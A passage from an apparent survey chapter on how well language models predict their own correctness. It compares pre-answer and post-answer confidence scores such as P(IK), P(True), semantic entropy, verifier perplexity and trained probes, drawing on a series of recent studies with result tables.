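Probes need labelled examples and access to the model's activations. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no labelled examples. The prompt asks the model to say, "Yes" or "No", whether it can answer the question accurately. Without generating a reply, the method compares the probabilities of the two words as the next token, and the share that goes to "Yes" is the confidence score, P(YES). A refinement called Internal Confidence makes the same calculation at earlier layers and at the last few tokens of the prompt, then takes a weighted average. The weights shrink with distance from the last layer and the last token.

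Internal Confidence had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.72 on trivia, science questions and GSM8K for three models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. It took about 0.3 seconds per question, while the scores that need a written answer took between 2.5 and 181 seconds. With the largest model, seven of the eight answer-based scores ranked questions better than Internal Confidence on TriviaQA, but only one did on GSM8K. Internal Confidence also had a calibration error of 0.27 for that model on TriviaQA, so an operator needs to correct its values before using a threshold derived from costs.

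Some of these results may involve little self-assessment. One baseline adds up how improbable each token of the question is under the model, so its score rises with length and unusual wording. On GSM8K, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.66 for both of the larger models, while Internal Confidence had 0.66 and 0.67.

The yes-or-no prompt does worst on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. P(YES) had an AUROC there of 0.40 for the smallest model and 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, so it tended to be higher for questions the models got wrong. Choosing the best layer with 100 labelled questions raised the AUROC of Internal Confidence to 0.56 and 0.63, but the method then needs training data.

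Users without access to a model's internals can ask it to state a probability in words. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. The researchers turned reasoning off so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

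A second experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failed one, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract, or none, would on average earn nothing. The models' choices were close to optimal given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. As results came in, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. Its ranking of the tasks did not improve, but the ranking was already usable, and the model in effect raised its threshold for accepting. GPT-4.1 was also shown its failures, but it barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

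More recent models still overestimate their success. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, average predicted success was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates did.

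Asking models only about their confidence may limit how well they predict success. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) also asked models how much effort a task takes and how able they are to do it. The models gave most of these ratings after answering, but in one experiment they reflected first and then chose whether to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% of a set of hard questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, 32.2% of the answers it gave were right. This rose to 35.2% when it first reflected on its confidence, 39.4% when it reflected on effort, and 41.5% when it reflected on confidence, effort and ability together.

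These gains were not measured at matched coverage, so effort's advantage over confidence could come partly from declining more questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues judge the abstentions by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of failures that the model avoided. A model that fails often can score well on F1 by declining everything. Reflecting on effort raised Claude's F1 from 0.32 to 0.59, but Claude could have scored 0.84 by declining every question, because it fails 72% of them. The method also did not help every model, as it slightly lowered selective accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly ever abstained usefully under any prompt.

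### Knowledge, difficulty or familiarity

A low score for the question about Adam Kalai's dissertation could mean that this model hasn't learned the title, that exact dissertation titles are hard for any model, or that the name is rare in the training data. The system should abstain here whatever the reason. The distinction matters when the model can't answer a question that looks easy or can answer one that looks hard.

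Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of the reported success of pre-answer prediction comes from the questions rather than from the model's knowledge. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others, so a predictor could do well just by recognising the subject. A predictor can also use the question's format, since a guess between two options is right half the time. It can even learn which topics tend to have faulty answer keys. For example, a dataset may accept only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he worked in several.

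Seo and colleagues estimate the model-specific part of a predictor's performance by subtracting the performance achievable from information about the question alone. This method attributes to the question any information that is available from both the question and the model. It also treats a model's weakness in history as a shortcut, although an operator whose users ask about history has good reason to use it. Shortcuts become a problem when the mix of questions changes, as happened when the text-only predictor moved from trivia to arithmetic.

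Each AMC problem has a difficulty rating based on the results of large numbers of students, so difficulty for people can be compared directly with difficulty for models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict these ratings and, separately, each model's success rate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.83 to 0.87 for the human ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' success rates. Noise in the labels probably explains some of that gap, since the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B come from only five attempts per problem. At every reasoning setting, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, which suggests that the probes do not work by tracking human difficulty.

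A score could still reflect how difficult a question is for language models in general, which is harder to rule out. If the score draws on what a particular model knows, that model's activations should predict its success better than another model's. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images, using probes that predict accuracy on whole kinds of question. A probe worked for only one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash. The probe's partial correlation with accuracy was 0.44 using the model's own activations, and 0.35 and 0.33 using those of two other models. The 0.09 advantage over the higher of these two has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.28, so it could easily be zero. However, a test on whole kinds of question can't detect knowledge of single facts, and the two-model experiment on P(IK) did find a small effect at that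 level.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for text. Its probe uses activations from 48 tokens into the model's reasoning, usually before any answer appears. Across questions, a baseline built from features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. The activations also carried some information about which of two attempts at the same question would succeed. A score based on the question alone would be the same for both attempts, so this information must come from the reasoning already under way.

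Familiarity is the least tested of the three explanations, but some individual cases point to it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the birth-year questions with the most extreme scores for Mistral 7B. The highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring wrong answers included one for A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The model gave 1892, which is ten years too late. Milne is famous enough for the question to look easy, and the question contains no sign of the error, but a judge that sees the written date can at least check it.

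## Judging an answer already written

After Mistral 7B has written that A. A. Milne was born in 1892, a system can use the answer as well as the question to estimate confidence. It can use the probability the model assigned to each token of the answer, sample further answers to check whether they agree, or prompt the same model or a different one to judge whether the date is right.

### How probable the wording was

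A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the cheapest score needs no further computation. For a question x and an answer y of l tokens, the total log-probability is

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the l tokens. The length-averaged version divides this by l.

Suppose one model answers "1892" as a single token with probability 0.5, a log-probability of −0.69. Another writes "He was born in 1892", with a probability of 0.6 for each of the first four words and 0.5 for the date. Its total log-probability is −2.74 and its average is −0.55. Both models gave the date the same probability, but the second looks far less sure than the first by the total and slightly more sure by the average.

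Whether an answer's length should influence its confidence score depends on the task. Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens because harder programming problems need longer answers, and they didn't want length to influence the score. That influence might be useful for deciding when to abstain. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026), answer length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85 on MATH500, a subset of the MATH competition problems, but only 0.48 to 0.63 on GSM8K.

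Neither version separates the claim from its wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about the first president, but the model splits probability between them. It can therefore give a low probability to any one wording even when its confidence in the fact is very high.

### Whether repeated answers agree

Kadavath and colleagues also sampled 200 answers per question and measured the entropy of the answers' wording, which is low when a model keeps writing the same thing. Entropy helped identify which questions a model could answer, but on programming problems it became less useful as models grew. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different correct programs.

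Semantic entropy reduces the effect of wording by grouping the answers by meaning first. In the version that *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes, two answers belong to the same cluster if a separate language-inference model finds that each implies the other. The score is then

−Σ p(c) log p(c),

summed over the clusters c. If six of ten sampled answers date Milne's birth to 1892, three to 1882 and one to 1879, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten give the same year, it is zero, even when the year is wrong. The example takes p(c) to be the share of samples in each cluster. *HARDEN* (2026) also uses an older version that weights each sample by its length-averaged likelihood.

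Semantic entropy does better than the answer's likelihood in most of the selective-prediction comparisons in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026).

But semantic entropy has only one value per question. It is 0.90 whether the system is about to release 1892 or 1882, so its within-question discrimination is exactly 0.5. It therefore works more like an estimate of the success rate than a judgement of one answer, even though the model has to write several answers first. The share of samples that agree with the answer about to be released does depend on that answer, and is 0.6 for 1892 and 0.3 for 1882. Both measures require extra samples.

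### Asking whether the answer is true

The P(True) prompt ends with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability that the model replies "(A)". In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had each model judge its own answers this way on trivia, LAMBADA, arithmetic, GSM8K and programming.

With a fixed prompt of six general examples, counted as zero-shot, confidence scores were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. The largest model's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Adding 20 examples from the task itself improved calibration more than it improved this separation.

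Listing five sampled answers in the prompt before asking about one of them helped considerably on the three short-answer tasks. The list shows the judge how often the model gave each answer, which is much the same evidence that semantic entropy uses. The gain was smaller on GSM8K and programming, where the samples are whole solutions. Two long solutions rarely match word for word, which may make agreement harder to spot.

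Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap was wider for larger models. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. But the comparison doesn't hold coverage fixed, so the gap could also have widened because fewer of the larger models' answers scored above 0.5.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested self-evaluation as a rule for replacing weak answers with "I don't know". For each TruthfulQA question, they sampled four answers and removed duplicates. In one method, they asked the model to pick the best answer by letter. In another, much like P(True), they asked it whether a single answer was correct. In a hybrid, they had the model pick by letter, scored the chosen answer with the yes-or-no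 question, and subtracted the probability the model gave to "none of the above". The table shows how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones.

| Score | AUROC, PaLM-2 Large | AUROC, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 0.398 | 0.405 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 0.501 | 0.421 |
| Pick by letter | 0.532 | 0.480 |
| Pick by letter, with "none of the above" | 0.726 | – |
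| Yes or no | 0.738 | 0.485 |
| Yes or no, with the other answers shown | 0.688 | 0.514 |
| Hybrid, with "none of the above" | 0.753 | – |

Self-evaluation was far better than likelihood for PaLM-2. It also improved on likelihood for GPT-3, but stayed near chance. (OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities that the "none of the above" scores need.) The rows aren't strictly comparable because each method also chose which sampled answer to return, so PaLM-2's accuracy varied from 48% to 59%.

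Showing the other answers, which had helped in 2022, made PaLM-2's judgements worse, possibly because duplicates had been removed and the prompt no longer showed which answer the model gave most often. The "none of the above" result need not conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that their models were biased against choosing that option. Ren and colleagues only used the option's probability to rank answers, and a bias that lowers it equally for every question doesn't change the ranking.

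A system can also ask the model to state its confidence in the answer as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, given a minimal prompt, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A threshold on these percentages can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The entropy of the model's token probabilities separates them considerably better.

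Training helps models judge their answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewards a model for stating well-founded confidence after it finishes reasoning. After this training, the model stated low confidence for most of its errors, and the rate of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell more than tenfold.

### When self-checking beats likelihood

P(True) requires another pass through the model, so it is worth using only if it outperforms scores that are already available. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared them on five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and a version of TruthfulQA. Rather than having the models write answers, Phalod computed the log-probability of each option, rescaled the options' scores to add up to 1, and used the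 top option's share as the confidence. Phalod applied P(True) to the option with the best length-averaged score. Each cell gives the AUROC on ARC-Challenge, then on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Length-averaged | Total | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 / 0.593 | 0.753 / 0.742 | 0.886 / 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 / 0.590 | 0.693 / 0.659 | 0.759 / 0.608 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 / 0.611 | 0.693 / 0.634 | 0.765 / 0.548 |
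| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 / 0.614 | 0.533 / 0.578 | 0.463 / 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 / 0.562 | 0.537 / 0.503 | 0.525 / 0.363 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked answers best for the first three models. The other two got 28% of the questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little knowledge for any score to detect. On TruthfulQA, P(True) was not the best score for any model, and TinyLlama tended to give higher values to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

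Phalod suggests that a model may notice a mistake in its reasoning more easily than a false statement that reads fluently, but adds that the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

Even the wins on ARC-Challenge are narrower than the AUROCs suggest. If an operator tolerates 10% errors, Qwen-7B can answer 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using total log-probability and less than 1% using the length-averaged score. But when it answers 80% of the questions, 27.1% of its answers are wrong using P(True) and 23.5% using total log-probability. Total log-probability is also used to choose the answers it ranks, and presumably more of those answers are right, which makes up for its weaker ranking.

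Total log-probability was the worst score in Ren and colleagues' test on TruthfulQA and the best for three models in Phalod's test. The answer format probably explains the difference. The score compares several answers to one question when the options are fixed, but it compares sentences of different lengths and styles across questions when the answers are free text.

P(True) also depended on the prompt. Reframing the check as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked answers well but had a calibration error of 0.239, compared with 0.155 for the total score.

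### A second model's reading

A second model can judge an answer without anyone asking its opinion. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a verifier model the question and another model's answer, and measure how improbable the verifier finds the answer's tokens. Their main score is the verifier's perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_v(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})),

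where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_v is the verifier's probability. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 10. A higher value means more disagreement. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability.

A related score is the verifier's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token at each point in the answer. Neither score requires the verifier to write anything. The table gives average AUROCs over pairs of small open models in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the answering model's by more than five percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

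| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Answering model's semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Verifier's perplexity | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Verifier's entropy | 0.628 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verifier asked if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Verifier answers too, and the system compares | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

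In a separate GSM8K test on eight pairs, the explicit question averaged only 0.463, worse than guessing, while the verifier's perplexity averaged 0.663. But the same eight pairs also appear in the larger comparison, where the explicit question averages 0.625 and perplexity 0.666. The choice of pairs therefore can't explain the explicit question's lower score in the smaller test. Something else about the test must have differed, so 0.463 is weak evidence that such prompts mislead.

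The near-chance result on TriviaQA also does not apply to every model. Terven and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.779 on that dataset when Qwen3-14B judged its own answers with P(True). The verifiers in Gorbett and Jana's study had at most 8 billion parameters.

The highest figure, 0.898, comes from having the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, solve the GSM8K problem itself. It solved 90% of these problems, more than any of the models it checked, so an operator who can have it solve the problem might as well return the verifier's answer.

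The verifier's greater knowledge doesn't fully explain how well perplexity works, though. On MMLU, perplexity's AUROC was unrelated to how much more accurate the verifier was, and the best result (0.896) came from two 7-billion-parameter models from different families. Perplexity failed when the two models had similar weaknesses. For Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions with a source text supplied, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85.

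### Why self-checking isn't independent

When a model checks its own answer, it also uses that answer as evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this effect by giving models advice about questions they had already answered, with their first answer either visible or hidden. The models changed their answers 17.2% of the time when they could see the first one and 33.2% of the time when they couldn't. Seeing the first answer also raised their confidence in it.

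A related effect appears when a model continues from its own mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models often fail to fix an error in their own output that they do fix when someone else presents it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averages 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors, but didn't do so unprompted.

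A P(True) prompt in a fresh context may avoid some of this, because it presents the answer as a proposal without saying who wrote it. But the same weights still produce and assess the answer, which is the other source of dependence. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images, then judged the answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, compared with 25% for the imaginary check in the hundred-question example.

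Such a figure could mean that the judges accept almost anything. Jin and colleagues therefore also had every model judge every other model's wrong answers, without saying which model wrote them. After they adjusted for lenient judges and for errors that fool every judge, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own.

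They also hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one, so hiding the answer isn't enough.

A narrower check did better. When a second attempt disagreed with an accepted answer, the system identified the smallest visible difference between the two answers, such as which side of the image a finding is on. The model then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones.

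Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found the same dependence in text, using 37 models and nine tasks. They subtracted the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of those a verifier accepted. If rejected answers count as abstentions, the difference is the gain in selective accuracy over answering everything. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

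Training models to reason made them better at judging answers from other model families but worse at judging their own, probably because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A reasoning model's answer has therefore often passed one self-check before the model is asked to judge it again for P(True). Training aimed specifically at verification can help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions. Developers can also train a separate scorer on labelled answers.

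The benefit of checking also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues measured larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on tests of knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check even if it was hard to fill in. But to reject 1892 as Milne's birth year, the judge has to know something about when he was born, and a model judging its own answer has to draw that knowledge from the same weights that produced the wrong date.

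## The two triggers measured on the same questions

Reading the answer would never make an ideal judge's confidence estimates worse, but models are far from ideal judges of their own work. Several research teams have therefore collected confidence estimates before and after the answer and scored both against the same outcome. Seeing the answer usually improves the ranking, but the size of the gain varies widely, and in a few cases the ranking gets worse.

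### Confidence stated in words

Kale asked seven models to state their confidence as a percentage. Kale first told each model to estimate its chance of solving a problem without solving it. After the model answered, Kale gave it a further prompt containing the problem and its answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The problems came from nine datasets covering factual recall, mathematics and logic. The table gives the AUROC of the confidence stated before and after answering. The five open models are from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have up to 32 billion parameters.

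| Model | Factual recall | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.70 |
| Five open models, average | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.59 |

Every open model's AUROC was higher after answering than before in every domain, by 0.02 to 0.08. The two closed models' average fell only in logic, from 0.73 to 0.70. GPT-5.4 hardly changed there, so the fall comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose confidence ranked logic problems better before it had worked on them.

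*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) reports on the same two closed models a few months later. Its AUROCs match the earlier ones to two decimals, but it reports them for three individual datasets: 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions from an online forum and 400 riddles. The earlier paper doesn't list the forum questions among its nine datasets. The two papers therefore probably describe a single experiment on the closed models, and the second shouldn't count as a replication.

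Both papers report a calibration error of 0.34 for Claude before it answers logic problems, but the error afterward is 0.27 in the first paper and 0.472 in the second. It is therefore unclear whether answering improved Claude's calibration on logic or made it much worse, though both papers report the worse ranking.

Most of the changes for the closed models are small compared with their error margins. The clear exception is Claude's gain in mathematics, from 0.500 ± 0.092 to 0.791 ± 0.085, though this may be partly an artefact of Kale's 450-token output limit. The limit could have cut some long solutions short, and an unfinished solution is easy to recognise as a failure.

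Neither estimate was much use for obscure local facts. On 201 questions that native Marathi speakers wrote from regional news reports, GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.521 before answering and 0.579 after, and Claude's was 0.558 and 0.616. Translating the standard questions into Marathi changed calibration much less, so the language itself is unlikely to be the main problem. Waiting for the answer raised AUROC by about as much as on ordinary trivia, but from a starting point close to chance.

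### Reading the activations, and distillation

A model's stated percentage may leave out information that its activations contain. For the five open models, Kale also trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each confidence prompt. One probe saw a prompt with only the question, and the other saw a prompt with the question and the answer. A third predictor, which Kale calls future confidence distillation, sees only the question but learns from the answer probe. These are their average AUROCs:

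| Domain | Question probe | Distilled predictor | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The answer probe is best in all three domains, but the question probe also beats the percentages that the same models stated after answering, whose scores averaged 0.66, 0.59 and 0.62. An operator with labelled questions and access to the activations could therefore gain more from a question probe than from asking the model how sure it is after it answers. The probes have an advantage, though, because they were trained on about 1,000 labelled questions and the stated percentages required no training.

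Distillation works in three steps. Kale first trains the answer probe on right and wrong answers in the usual way. The probe then gives each training answer i a score t_i, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Finally, a ridge regression (a linear fit that discourages large weights) learns to predict those scores from the question's activations h_i, by minimising

Σ (D(h_i) − t_i)²,

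where D is the distilled predictor. The answer probe is no longer needed after training, so the system can decide whether to abstain before it writes anything.

A pre-answer predictor can improve when it is trained on the answer probe's scores, even though it has no access to the answer, probably because the scores are more informative training targets than the labels. Suppose the model gets two questions wrong, one by a narrow margin and one by a wide margin. The label is 0 for both, but the answer probe might give them 0.45 and 0.05. The success rates used to train P(IK) have the same advantage over single outcomes.

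All the models in this experiment used greedy decoding, so the gap between the two probes reflects only how hard it is to extract the information from the question. The distilled predictor closes part of that gap using the same activations as the question probe, so some of the apparent advantage of waiting for the answer came from how the question probe was trained.

How much of the gap distillation closes is less certain than the paper suggests. Kale defines recovery as the share of the gap between the two probes that the distilled predictor makes up. For factual recall, the averages in the table give

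(0.731 − 0.696) / (0.756 − 0.696) = 0.035 / 0.060 = 58%.

The same calculation gives 72% for logic and 53% for mathematics. The paper reports 66.1%, 58.5% and 31.7%, without explaining how these were averaged. Kale may have calculated a percentage for each model or dataset and then averaged the percentages. If distillation recovers 0.08 of a 0.10 gap for one model and none of a 0.02 gap for another, the average of the two percentages is 40%, but the total recovered is 0.08 out of 0.12, or 67%. This can't be checked without the separate results, so the AUROCs themselves are the safer guide.

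Kale also reports that distillation needs few examples, since the distilled predictor is already better calibrated than the question probe when both train on 25. The comparison is uneven because the distilled predictor benefited indirectly from the full set of labels, which had been used to train the answer probe that supplied its targets. The distilled predictor also transferred to new datasets in the same domain, but not across domains. There, both predictors' calibration errors stayed above 0.55 regardless of the number of examples, which would make any fixed threshold useless.

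### Adding the answer one piece at a time

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much the claim in a model's answer and the text around it each help predict whether the answer is right. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to make this prediction and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One version of this "correctness model" was given only the question, another was also given the letter of the chosen option, and the last was given the whole response.

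The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The specific predictor was trained on about 10,000 results from that model alone, and the general predictor was trained on results from eight models.

| Input | Specific predictor | General predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

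For the specific predictor, the letter added 0.075 and the rest of the response another 0.047. For the general predictor, the gains were 0.071 and 0.038. Both totals are larger than any gap between Kale's probes, although the two studies used different questions and kinds of predictor.

Once the predictor sees the answer letter, it can use its own knowledge of the subject to judge whether the model chose the right option. Xiao and colleagues attribute the further gain from the full response to phrasing, since a hesitant answer is more likely to be wrong. But the responses averaged 198 tokens, and those to mathematics questions often included long working. The predictor could have detected mistakes in the working as well as a hesitant tone, and the experiment can't separate the two.

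The general predictor also did better than the specific predictor when both were given only the question, scoring 0.781 against 0.735. That improvement is more than half of what the specific predictor gained from being given the letter, which raised its score to 0.810. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so results from seven other models help to predict the failures of the eighth. As with distillation, better training partly made up for the pre-answer predictor's lack of access to the answer.

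Xiao and colleagues also tested whether models predict their own success better than another model's. They fine-tuned pairs of similar-sized models to predict both their own results and each other's. The last column shows how much the full response added to the AUROC.

| Model answering | Model predicting | Question only | Full response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.041 |
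| Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.703 | 0.804 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Itself | 0.730 | 0.791 | 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.737 | 0.790 | 0.053 |

They conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness. Self-prediction from the question alone is ahead by only about 0.01, averaged over each pair, which is too small to matter for abstention. This fits the two-model experiment on P(IK), where the model-specific part of the signal was real but weak. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) provides similar evidence. When its researchers asked models before a task whether they could do it, the models' overall confidence was a poor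 guide to their overall performance, and models that were more confident on one benchmark tended to be more confident on others.

When the full response is available, self-prediction scores about 0.015 lower on average than prediction by a different model, so a post-answer score may be better if it comes from a different model. A pre-answer score doesn't have to come from the model that will answer either.

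Xiao and colleagues are the only team here to report coverage. When they allowed 5% of the released answers to be wrong, the general predictor gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama-3-70B's own P(True) and 10.8% more than a specific predictor. All three scores use the written response, so the figures show the benefit of a better post-answer score but don't compare post-answer with pre-answer confidence.

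### Coding tasks, where review did worse

Reading the finished work did not help in a study of much longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The tasks required changes to about 107 lines of code on average, and the models worked as agents, reading and editing files over many steps. Before the work began, another copy of the same model, which could read the project, estimated the chance of success. Afterwards, a reviewing copy saw the finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

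A second kind of reviewer had instructions to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate. Each table cell gives the AUROC, then the average estimated chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Standard review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 (70%) | 0.58 (73%) | 0.55 (61%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 (99%) | 0.51 (77%) | 0.57 (62%) |
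| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 (64%) | 0.55 (61%) | 0.64 (47%) |

All the estimates were far too high. After standard review, Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but its work succeeded 22% of the time. Its estimates beforehand averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary between easy and hard tasks.

For all three models, the estimate made before the work ranked tasks better than standard review did, but the evidence for this is weak. Even for Claude, which has the largest difference, the 95% intervals overlap (0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it). Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models show the same pattern. But if there were no real difference, three independent results would all agree in direction one time in four, and these three aren't fully independent because the models attempted the same tasks. It is safer to conclude that standard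 review showed no sign of the improvement that is possible in theory.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change draws the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the model would have to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which the browser is built on. The reviewer saw tidy code that included such a name and raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

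The bug-finding instructions were meant to counteract this. In another task, the standard reviewer gave 85% to a one-line change that added a missing field to a list. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave 25%. This change failed too. Across all tasks, the bug-finding instructions reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

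Any instruction that makes a reviewer more pessimistic will improve the calibration of estimates that are far too high, whether or not the reviewer finds real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for successful and failed changes. For GPT, they fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates without making the reviewer better at telling successes from failures. Rescaling the standard reviewer's estimates with a logistic curve cut the calibration error to 0.01, far below the error with the bug-finding prompt.

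The other two reviewers seemed to find real problems. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, though these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Even with the new prompt, Claude's ranking was only as good as it had been before the work, and GPT did slightly worse than with standard review.

Estimates made during the work were no more helpful. The estimated chance of success fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs, and it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). A system that stopped whenever confidence dropped would have lost many good solutions.

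### Why the results disagree

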